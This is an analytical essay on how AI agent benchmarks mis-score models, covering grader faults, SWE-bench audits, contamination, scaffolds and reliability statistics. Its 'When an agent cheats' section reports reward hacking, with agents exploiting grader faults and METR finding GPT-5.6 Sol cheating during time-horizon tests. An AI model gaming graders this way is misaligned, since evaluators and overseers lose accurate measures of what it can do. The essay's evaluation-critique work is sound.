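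Most of these tests also stop when the agent hands in its work. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which has agents run a simulated business, criticises long tasks of this kind because they don't show whether an agent can learn from its history or keep track of hundreds of connected jobs. AA-Briefcase's projects last several simulated weeks, but the agent does each task in a separate run, without access to its earlier submissions. An error in the first week's financial model therefore can't carry over into the third week's board presentation, as it could in a real company.

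Sun and colleagues argue that strong test results have had little economic effect largely because the tests measured the wrong things, and that agents able to pass Agents' Last Exam would be ready for industrial use. Better tests would probably close only part of the gap between scores and economic effect, because an office that receives ten times as many financial models may face the same review backlog as software teams.

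They also observe that progress in a field tends to speed up once it has a popular test with checkable answers. But developers may improve their models mainly on work that resembles the test rather than across the whole field. OpenAI already cites Agents' Last Exam in its announcement of GPT-5.6. GDPx's tasks come from start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, so some models may have been trained on similar material.

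Keeping tasks secret prevents models from memorising the answers, but developers can still train them on similar work. Mazeika and colleagues released 10 of their 240 projects, Sun and colleagues released about a tenth of their tasks, and Artificial Analysis published only a demonstration project that doesn't count towards the score. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the graders were right. By contrast, *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) publishes all its office tasks with their files, grading code, estimated human working time and price, which makes the test easier to check and to train on.

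Price can change which model looks best. On GDPx, Opus 5.5 cost $51.41 per task, GPT-6 Astra $53.99 and Gemini 4 Carbon $16.29. If one treats the scores as success rates, each success would cost about $428 with Opus 5.5, $562 with GPT-6 Astra and $149 with Gemini 4 Carbon. Opus 5.5 has the highest score, but Carbon would be the cheapest source of finished work if the buyer could tell successes from failures. Since roughly nine in ten attempts fail, somebody would have to check them all, and at a professional's hourly rate that could easily cost more than the model.

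## How tasks and graders are built, and how scores go wrong

Mistakes in a benchmark's tasks or grader can change a score as much as the choice between strict marking and partial credit, and readers can't see these mistakes on a leaderboard.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting an agentic score. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Outcome validity means an agent passes if and only if it has done the task. In SWE-bench, a bug report that leaves out essential information breaks task validity, because even an excellent programmer would fail. Tests that accept a patch that doesn't fix the bug break outcome validity.

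### An audit of ten agentic benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks with public code, including SWE-bench Verified, τ-bench, GAIA and OSWorld. Seven failed at least one task-validity check, and seven failed at least one outcome-validity check.

OSWorld, the computer-use test, lost some of its task validity after its release because some of its tasks use live websites that later changed. By the time of the audit, these changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser, so even an agent with the right ability could not pass them. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. That is the largest drop possible, since the broken tasks make up 28 per cent of the Chrome tasks.

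KernelBench, which has models write small programs for graphics chips, had a problem with outcome validity. Its grader compared each program's results on random numbers with those of a correct program, but it never changed the data's shape or memory layout. Programs that would fail on other shapes therefore passed, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

The best-known example comes from τ-bench. In 38 per cent of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent refuses and leaves the database unchanged, but an agent that returns nothing has the same effect on the database, so it passes all these tasks. It scores 38 per cent overall, compared with 35 per cent for an agent running on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues reasonably classify this both as a failure of task validity, because an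 agent can pass without knowing the ticketing rules, and, in their checklist, as a failure of outcome validity, because the grader gives a refusal and an empty response the same score.

This fault also raises the scores of real models. *J-tau* (2026), a paper on a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that small models such as Qwen3.5-4B score much lower when empty and malformed replies count as failures.

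The seven-out-of-ten figures do not mean that most tasks in these benchmarks are faulty. MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, lost marks on task validity only because its prompts did not state the versions of tools such as Python. The checklist can also miss serious faults. SWE-bench Verified passed every check of task validity, partly because each task had a human-written patch, which seemed to show that an agent could solve it. τ-bench passed the check for correct answers because its makers had verified the answers by hand. A Princeton leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, now warns of known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

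### SWE-bench Verified under closer inspection

In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five top leaderboard entries had solved. Fourteen had unclear descriptions or overly strict tests. If the same share of the other unsolved tasks is faulty, the rate for the whole benchmark is about 6 per cent. Applying that share also to tasks that only one or two of the entries had solved gives 10 per cent. Brand and Denain judged the tasks strictly because they wanted an upper bound.

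OpenAI published a larger audit in February 2026. The company selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in at least 59.4 per cent, or about 82 tasks. In about 49 of these, the tests required details of the solution that the task description did not mention. In about 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. The remaining seven had other faults.

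In one task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In a task from sympy, the human programmer fixed three problems at once. The model's task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected, which were ones a strong model often failed. Models fail impossible tasks, so the selection was bound to include many of them. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16 per cent of all 500. If 59.4 per cent of the full set rejected correct work, a model could hardly score above 41 per cent without having seen the answers, but the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

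The other 362 tasks are probably much less likely to have tests that are too strict, since o3 solved them consistently. But OpenAI did not audit them, and some may have tests that are too lenient. If OpenAI's engineers were right about the 82 tasks, the error rate for the whole benchmark is at least 16 per cent, well above Brand and Denain's upper bound.

### Signs of memorised solutions

OpenAI's audit also found signs of contamination. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. Each of the three sometimes reproduced the human patch or exact details of the task description. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them, a second model checked the strongest examples for leaks.

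This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much their scores gained. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which is a better clue to the size of the effect. One of them required an option called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the option had appeared in about version 4.1 of the web framework Django.

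Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. The best score had risen by 6.0 points over the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. Memory could account for a gain of that size, though it may not explain this one, because some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses and earlier models may have solved some of them too. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work and stopped reporting the benchmark.

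### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

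This audit began with an automatic filter, which flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the whole public set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). These percentages are not directly comparable with the 59.4 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, which is not a share of the whole set. The comparable figure for SWE-bench Pro is 87 per cent, the share of flagged tasks that the engineers judged broken.

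If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, and a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 66 per cent. The top model scored 80.3 per cent, so it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, or at least 56 using the lower count of broken tasks.

Tests that check too little explain part of this, because incomplete work can pass them. The engineers considered such tests the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. That still leaves at least 36 tasks that the model passed even though the engineers considered the tests or instructions unfair. The model may have guessed what the tests wanted or remembered the original code, or the engineers may have been too harsh. How well the score reflects the model's ability depends on which explanation is right.

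OpenAI traces many of the faults to the source of the tasks. Taking tasks from real work makes a benchmark more realistic, but programmers write a pull request's tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues. The tests aren't designed to be fair to someone who has read only the issue.

### Errors in question sets

Knowledge benchmarks contain errors too. Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). They estimate that 6.49 per cent of all MMLU questions contain an error. Some have a wrong answer in the key, some have two correct options or none, and others leave out necessary information. For example, one econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is not in the test.

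The errors are concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57 per cent of the checked questions were faulty, including one whose marked answer was that preventing Ebola outbreaks involved sending the American army to West Africa. When Gema and colleagues counted only the sound virology questions, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first. But only 43 sound questions remained, and a single question separated first place from fifth, so the corrected ranking was not much more reliable than the faulty one.

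In professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the wrong answers, since ability alone should not lead to them. Contamination is plausible, but a question can also count as faulty because it is unclear, for instance when it doesn't say which country's law applies, and the answer in the key may still be the obvious one.

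FrontierMath has a much higher error rate. Models can run Python while solving its problems but submit only one answer to each, so the test is closer to a question set than to most agentic benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. When the review finished a month later, Epoch had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 per cent, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

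According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the corrections raised all models' scores but left their ranking similar. If every error had caused the grader to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 per cent on the old version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on the first three tiers of the corrected version.

The error rate therefore seems to depend more on how hard a test's tasks are to check than on whether the test is agentic. MMLU's questions mostly came from existing exams and textbooks. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so few people can find a mistake in one. The error estimates for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro fall between those for MMLU and FrontierMath.

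### Which way each fault moves the score

Faults in a benchmark can raise or lower scores. Over-strict grading lowers them, and it also happens outside coding tests. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-Bench task in which a customer cancels two bookings and asks what the other flights cost. The agent handled the cancellations correctly and gave the right total of $708 ($402 plus $306), but the grader failed it because the answer key wrongly required "1628".

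| Fault | Effect on scores | In knowledge tests | In agentic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Lowers | FrontierMath before its correction | The "1628" task in τ²-Bench |
| Requirements that nobody stated | Lowers | MMLU questions with missing context | The function name in the pylint task |
| Changed environment | Lowers | Rare | OSWorld's Chrome tasks |
| Lax grader | Raises | Credit for lucky guesses | KernelBench's limited inputs |
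| Contamination | Raises | Possibly memorised keys in MMLU | Human patches recalled from SWE-bench |

A simple formula shows what the combination does. Suppose a share *s* of tasks is so strict that every model fails them, and a share *l* is so lax that every model passes them. A model that completes a share *a* of the sound tasks then scores:

score = *l* + (1 - *s* - *l*) × *a*

With *s* = 0.2 and *l* = 0.1, a model that completes half of the sound tasks scores 45 per cent, and one that completes 70 per cent of them scores 59 per cent. The better model still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 14. A model that completes all of the sound tasks scores 80 per cent, and one that completes none scores 10 per cent. Faults that affect every model equally therefore distort individual scores and narrow the gaps between models but preserve the ranking, which fits what happened when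 Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath.

Faults that help some models more than others can also change the ranking. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents could pass 5.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with an incorrect patch. This put 24 per cent of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order, because entries near the top have similar scores. Contamination can have the same effect if one developer's training data contains more of the test than another's.

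Agentic scores are harder to correct for these faults. A grader that checks a single letter rarely accepts a wrong answer except by chance, so most errors in a question set lower scores. Agentic graders both accept failed work and reject correct work, and these errors can cancel out. In the example above, a model that completes a third of the sound tasks scores 33 per cent, which matches its true success rate only by coincidence.

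The errors an audit finds also tend to depend on which results it starts from. OpenAI's first audit and Brand and Denain's both started from tasks that models had failed, so they could find tests that were too strict but had little chance of finding tests that were too lax. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), which audited a data engineering benchmark, started from one agent's failures and concluded that the benchmark underestimated agents. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and acknowledges that this design cannot reveal wrongly awarded passes. METR's maintainer study started from patches that had passed and found wrongly awarded passes.

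### When an agent cheats

Reward hacking means getting a passing grade without doing the task the grader was meant to check. Unlike contamination, it happens during the test and doesn't require the agent to have seen the task before. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks and found that agents can exploit some of the graders to get unearned scores.

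In June 2026, METR (2026) showed how much this can matter when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it completes half the time. It counted as cheating any run in which the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. The model did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

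| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At the seven-month doubling time Kwa and colleagues originally measured, that gap equals more than two and a half years of progress. The middle estimate is the least certain because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks. The top of its interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

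METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure could understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. METR's method also depends on detecting the cheating, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often the model cheats.

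The usual rule seems the most sensible of the three for predicting accepted work, because an employer who discovers that an agent faked its results will not accept them. It could still produce too high a score if some cheating went unnoticed. To judge the model's overall ability, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

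Agentic benchmarks are particularly vulnerable to cheating because the tools and files that make a test resemble real work also make it easier for a model to interfere with its grade. A model that answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter has little opportunity to do this. Shao and colleagues argue that every step towards realism gives agents more to see and change, and therefore gives evaluators more to check.

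### Training in similar environments

Developers can also raise a score without contamination or cheating by training a model in environments that resemble the benchmark's. Both this training and an automatically graded agentic benchmark need tasks, an environment and a signal of success.

One argument is that this makes agentic scores lose their meaning, because a model trained in such environments learns habits that help only there, as well as how to do the work. It may learn how simulated customers phrase their requests, or which kinds of fault the tests usually check. Its score would then rise faster than its performance at real work, and any relationship researchers measured between the two before the training would no longer hold.

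For example, suppose that every 10-point gain on a customer service benchmark has come with a 5-point rise in the percentage of real requests that agents resolve. A developer then trains a model on simulated customers, and its benchmark score rises by 20 points. If the past relationship held, the percentage of real requests it resolves would rise by 10 points. But if half of the gain comes from habits that work only with simulated customers, the percentage would rise by only 5 points.

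Benchmarks influence how researchers train agents. Sierra, the company that made τ-bench, says that the weaknesses it exposed have prompted new work on planning and tool use, including a project in which agents improve by exploring simulated worlds. OpenAI makes a narrower claim about SWE-bench Verified, which concerns exposure to the benchmark's own tasks rather than training on similar ones. It says that improvements "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark at training time".

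The opposing view is that training in realistic environments is job training. An agent that has practised on thousands of simulated calls may well handle real calls better. If so, a higher score reflects a real improvement, even if the developer was aiming for the score. Which view is right depends on how much of the improvement carries over to real work, and that probably depends on how closely the environments resemble that work.

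The rise in SWE-bench Pro scores from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months could reflect much better programming ability, extensive training on similar tasks, or both. Scores on that benchmark alone can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would compare the same models' gains on SWE-bench Pro with their gains on a new benchmark that covers the same kind of work but uses different environments and graders. If the gains on the new benchmark were much smaller, most of the improvement would be specific to the old one. Comparing the gains on SWE-bench Pro with gains in accepted real work would be better still.

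Developers can also train models for knowledge benchmarks, using similar questions. Training towards the test therefore weakens the case for agentic benchmarks, by removing the advantage they might seem to have of being impossible to train for, without strengthening the case for knowledge benchmarks.

### Hidden tasks and fresh ones

Keeping tasks secret is the most direct protection against contamination. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's problems and normally reports scores on the rest. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so the problems are not equally secret from all developers.

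Losing outside checks can also let errors last longer. Outsiders found many of the faults in τ-bench and SWE-bench, while the errors in FrontierMath lasted from its launch in 2024 until Epoch AI's own review in 2026.

Evaluators can also keep adding new tasks, as they do for the question sets LiveBench and LiveCodeBench. Models released before a task existed cannot have trained on it. But if the new tasks are harder or easier than the old ones, this month's scores are not comparable with last month's.

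A more radical solution is to use problems that have no known answer. In September 2026, Epoch AI announced a set of 68 open mathematical problems written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. There is no solution to leak, and the checker rejects faulty proofs. The remaining risk is a mistake in translating a problem into Lean. AI translated 18 of the 68, and Epoch AI warns that there may be errors. Few kinds of work have an equally reliable checker, so this approach would be hard to extend to contracts or customer service.

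### Review, repair and retirement

Human reviewers can catch faults that no automatic check would detect, but they also miss some. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. At least 82 of the 500 later turned out to be faulty.

Reviewers need a rule for deciding whether the task or the agent caused a failure. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that an agent must be able to find everything it needs in the instructions, the files provided or the standard knowledge of the field. If it can't, the task is considered flawed, even if the agent also made mistakes. Running out of time because the agent chose a slow method counts as the agent's error.

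People can apply such rules fairly consistently. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, annotators agreed closely on whether the agent or the benchmark caused an error (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). OpenAI's engineers and AI investigators agreed less often on what kind of fault a SWE-bench Pro task had, with an overlap of 74 per cent.

AI can reduce the work of reviewing tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents a system that looks for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment before release, then leaves the decision to experts. But comparing these parts can miss a mistake they share. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors in tasks based on written policies and finds that the same mistake can affect both the reference answer and the procedure for checking it, so the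 two agree even though both are wrong.

Evaluators can repair a benchmark when they find faults. Sierra has adopted many user corrections to τ-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks, and Epoch AI has corrected FrontierMath. A repaired benchmark is effectively a new test, so a model may score higher on it than its predecessor did on the old version without being any better.

OpenAI instead retired SWE-bench Verified, and withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro about five months after recommending it. It now favours new tasks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. It also points to GDPval's privately written tasks and human graders, although that approach is slow and expensive. Frequent replacement makes it harder for developers to train for any one test. But replacing a benchmark every few months also makes it harder to measure progress from year to year. Evaluators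 have to run old models on the new test, and developers often withdraw old models.

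## How scaffolds, budgets and repeated runs change the result

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one scaffold and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, published both scores on the same day in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score reflects how many actions a model needs compared with people.

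The Standard scaffold gives every developer's model the same plain interface. The model decides what to write in its notes and carries those notes through the game. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own system for managing context. For Astra, this keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows long, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran both scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort (total costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

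| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

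The two best scores come from different effort levels, but effort explains almost none of the gap. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7 and 98.6 per cent.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the cause two months earlier. The official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

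The 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing Astra with other developers' models, because all the models get the same interface. The 99.9 per cent figure is more useful to someone who will run Astra with OpenAI's own features, which are also switched on in ChatGPT and Codex. Neither figure predicts how Astra would do in an office, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

Comparing scores from different scaffolds can exaggerate a model's improvement. OpenAI reported Astra's score of 99.9 per cent in its launch announcement and said the model had reached the test's ceiling. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press reports, including TNW's own, then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard scaffold. With the same scaffold for both models, the gain is 55 percentage points instead of 92.

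### Separating the model from its scaffold

A single comparison can't show how often scaffolds change results. Generalizability theory, a method psychologists developed for human tests, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each part of the test. In an essay exam, the parts might be the candidates, the questions and the examiners. An examiner who is strict with everyone lowers the marks without changing the ranking, but one who dislikes a particular candidate's style can change it. Statisticians call the second effect an interaction because it depends on the pairing of candidate and examiner.

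Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the method to agents, with models as the candidates and scaffolds as the examiners. They analysed 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs many agents under common conditions. The data cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and a model with two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models. The reliability of a ranking of models is:

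reliability = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/*n*ₜ + σ²(model × scaffold)/*n*ₛ + σ²(rest)/(*n*ₜ*n*ₛ)]

Here σ² is the variance from each source, *n*ₜ is the number of tasks and *n*ₛ is the number of scaffolds. The model × task term covers models that suit particular tasks, and the model × scaffold term covers models that suit particular scaffolds. The last term covers everything else, including chance. Each error term shrinks as the evaluator averages over more of its source, such as tasks or scaffolds.

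For the airline part of τ-bench, the customer service test, the paper attributes 3.5 per cent of the variance to models, 3.3 per cent to the model × task interaction, 2.0 per cent to the model × scaffold interaction and 38.6 per cent to the rest. The remaining variance, such as some tasks being harder for everyone, doesn't affect the ranking of models. With the benchmark's 50 tasks and one scaffold:

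0.035 / (0.035 + 0.033/50 + 0.020/1 + 0.386/50) ≈ 0.55

Hardy and colleagues' own estimate is 0.57, because they calculate reliability for many plausible sets of components and take the median. The leftover variance begins eleven times as large as the variance between models, but averaging over 50 tasks reduces it to 0.008. The model × scaffold term stays at 0.020 however many tasks the evaluator adds. The same components give these results for other designs:

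| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.64 |

Adding a second scaffold improves the ranking more than adding 450 tasks does. With a benchmark reliability of 0.55, a true correlation of 0.8 with real work would show up as about 0.59, even if real work were measured without noise.

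An evaluator may instead want to rank complete systems, each a model with its scaffold. The differences between scaffolds (18.0 per cent of the variance) and the model × scaffold interaction then both count as signal, because the scaffold is part of what the buyer gets. Reliability for the same 50 airline tasks rises to about 0.96 by the same kind of calculation, or 0.94 by the paper's estimate.

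### What more tasks can and cannot fix

Across the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. The lowest figure is for Online-Mind2Web, in which agents use live websites, and the highest is for CORE-Bench Hard, in which they reproduce results from published research. The rankings are therefore much more reliable for a company that buys an agent and uses it unchanged than for one that plans to put the top-ranked model into its own software.

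Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10. The airline test would improve the most, from 0.57 to 0.67. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and adding unlimited tasks would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Scaffolds also affect which tasks an agent solves, even when they barely change its total score. In the combined data, Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84 per cent probability that success on individual tasks varied more between scaffolds than between models. Two scaffolds with the same score can therefore be good at different jobs, a difference that a buyer with one job in mind won't see on a leaderboard.

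Some of these estimates rest on very little evidence. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. The 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified has 24 models in 26 model-scaffold combinations, so only two models ran with both scaffolds. The estimate of how scaffolds reorder models there depends heavily on those two models and on the statistical assumptions. The airline estimates rest on more data, with 23 models in 42 combinations. The models were also often close in ability, which lowers reliability just as range restriction lowers a correlation.

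Combining benchmarks helps when the aim is to rank models on agentic work in general. Hardy and colleagues project that, for the same total number of tasks, reliability would rise from 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. Differences between models that hold across benchmarks account for 3.2 per cent of the variance, and advantages confined to one benchmark account for almost as much, 3.1 per cent. Averaging over nine benchmarks cuts the 3.1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, but adding more tasks from the same benchmark does not reduce it.

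The pooled estimates also agreed better with four outside agentic benchmarks than simple averages of the nine scores did. The mean rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings order pairs of models) was 0.79 for the pooled estimates and 0.46 for the averages. But each comparison used between 6 and 20 models, and every interval for the difference included zero. A firm that only needs to process invoices may be better off with one good test of invoice processing, because a general ranking is designed to remove advantages specific to one kind of work.

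### Rankings that hold and scores that do not

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used data from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds to study whether an evaluator could run fewer tasks and still recover an agent's full result. One simple method keeps only the tasks on which 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents' attempts succeeded, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or nearly all fail do little to distinguish between agents. This removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks.

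The study tested several methods of choosing tasks, using agents that were left out of the earlier data. In some trials, these agents also used a scaffold that was missing from that data. The table shows the results of the best method for each benchmark, averaged across benchmarks. R² measures how accurately the formula predicted the full scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

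| Agents left out | Rank correlation | R² for the score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Agents that arrived later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

New scaffolds reduced the accuracy of predicted scores much more than that of predicted rankings. On Online-Mind2Web, R² fell below zero when the scaffold was new, while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. If a new scaffold helps every agent on the chosen tasks but not on the others, a formula based on older scaffolds will predict scores that are too high for all the agents, but it can still rank them correctly.

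These correlations are somewhat inflated. Ndzomga picked the best method for each benchmark after seeing the results, and across all methods the rank correlations averaged 0.85 to 0.91. The chosen tasks are also part of the full benchmark, so the two rankings share data. The study ranked agents, not models alone, so its results agree with Hardy and colleagues' high figures for systems and do not conflict with their low figures for models.

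Hardy and colleagues found the same weakness in absolute scores. When they asked whether a model would keep roughly the same score with other tasks and scaffolds, reliability was lower on all nine benchmarks and near zero on several. A rule such as "deploy any model that scores above 70 per cent" is therefore much riskier than choosing the better of two systems tested in the same way.

Entirely new tasks test a ranking more severely than a selection of the old ones. In the industrial maintenance competition, public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 in the planning track but at -0.13 among the 13 entries in the execution track. Patel and colleagues note that the 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores. Even a perfect hidden test would therefore have had to separate teams that the public test left tied.

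Patel and colleagues call the execution result suggestive, but they also cite it as partial support for their view that leaderboard rankings transfer poorly. Thirteen entries are too few to support that view. The tests they propose but have not run would be more informative. An evaluator could rank agents on tasks about chillers, then check whether the order holds for hydraulic pumps, or whether it holds when the tasks are reworded and "Chiller 6" is renamed "Unit-CHX-06". The pump test is closer to a buyer's problem, because a company's own work will usually differ from the benchmark in substance as well as wording.

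### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A benchmark score usually describes the average attempt, but many users need an agent to succeed every time. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing a task and its runs are independent, the chance that five runs all succeed is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. To succeed in all five runs 80 per cent of the time, it would need a success rate of about 96 per cent per run. The 2024 τ-bench paper reported the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs.

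Repeated runs instead help a user who can recognise a good result and discard the rest, because the same agent succeeds at least once in five runs 99.97 per cent of the time. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can come close to doing this, but a traveller can't discard a run in which the agent has already cancelled their ticket.

An average score doesn't show how often an agent would succeed on all five runs of a task. Suppose two agents each score 80 per cent on 100 tasks. One has an 80 per cent chance on every task, so it would complete about 33 of them five times in a row. The other always completes the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20, so it would complete 80 five times in a row. Its user can also learn which tasks not to give it. METR's results for GPT-5 fell between these extremes.

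In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks to see whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more capable. Accuracy rose considerably, but their overall reliability measure improved only slightly, and models from different developers had similar results.

That measure averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is whether repeated runs turn out alike. Robustness is whether the agent copes with tool failures, a changed data format or a reworded request, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because 99 harmless runs do not make up for one that deletes a database.

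The small improvement is a reason for caution, but agents' chances of succeeding five times in a row may have risen by more than it suggests. The consistency score also falls when an agent takes different steps or spends different amounts from run to run, which many users would not mind if the result were right every time. The part of the score that measures results can hide progress too. For each task it uses the formula (2*p* - 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds 10 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time both get 0.64, because both rates are equally far from 50 per cent. But the first agent has a 0.001 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row, while the second has a 59 per cent chance.

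Rabanser and colleagues' formula separates consistency from capability, as they intended. Someone deciding whether to hand over a job needs both, so success in all of *k* runs is more useful for that decision. The study came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

### What a budget buys

Agents can usually do better with more reasoning, more time or more money, so a score also depends on how much of each the evaluator allows. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard scaffold, Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. But it scored 35.2 per cent with no extra reasoning, which was better than at low effort, so the score did not rise steadily.

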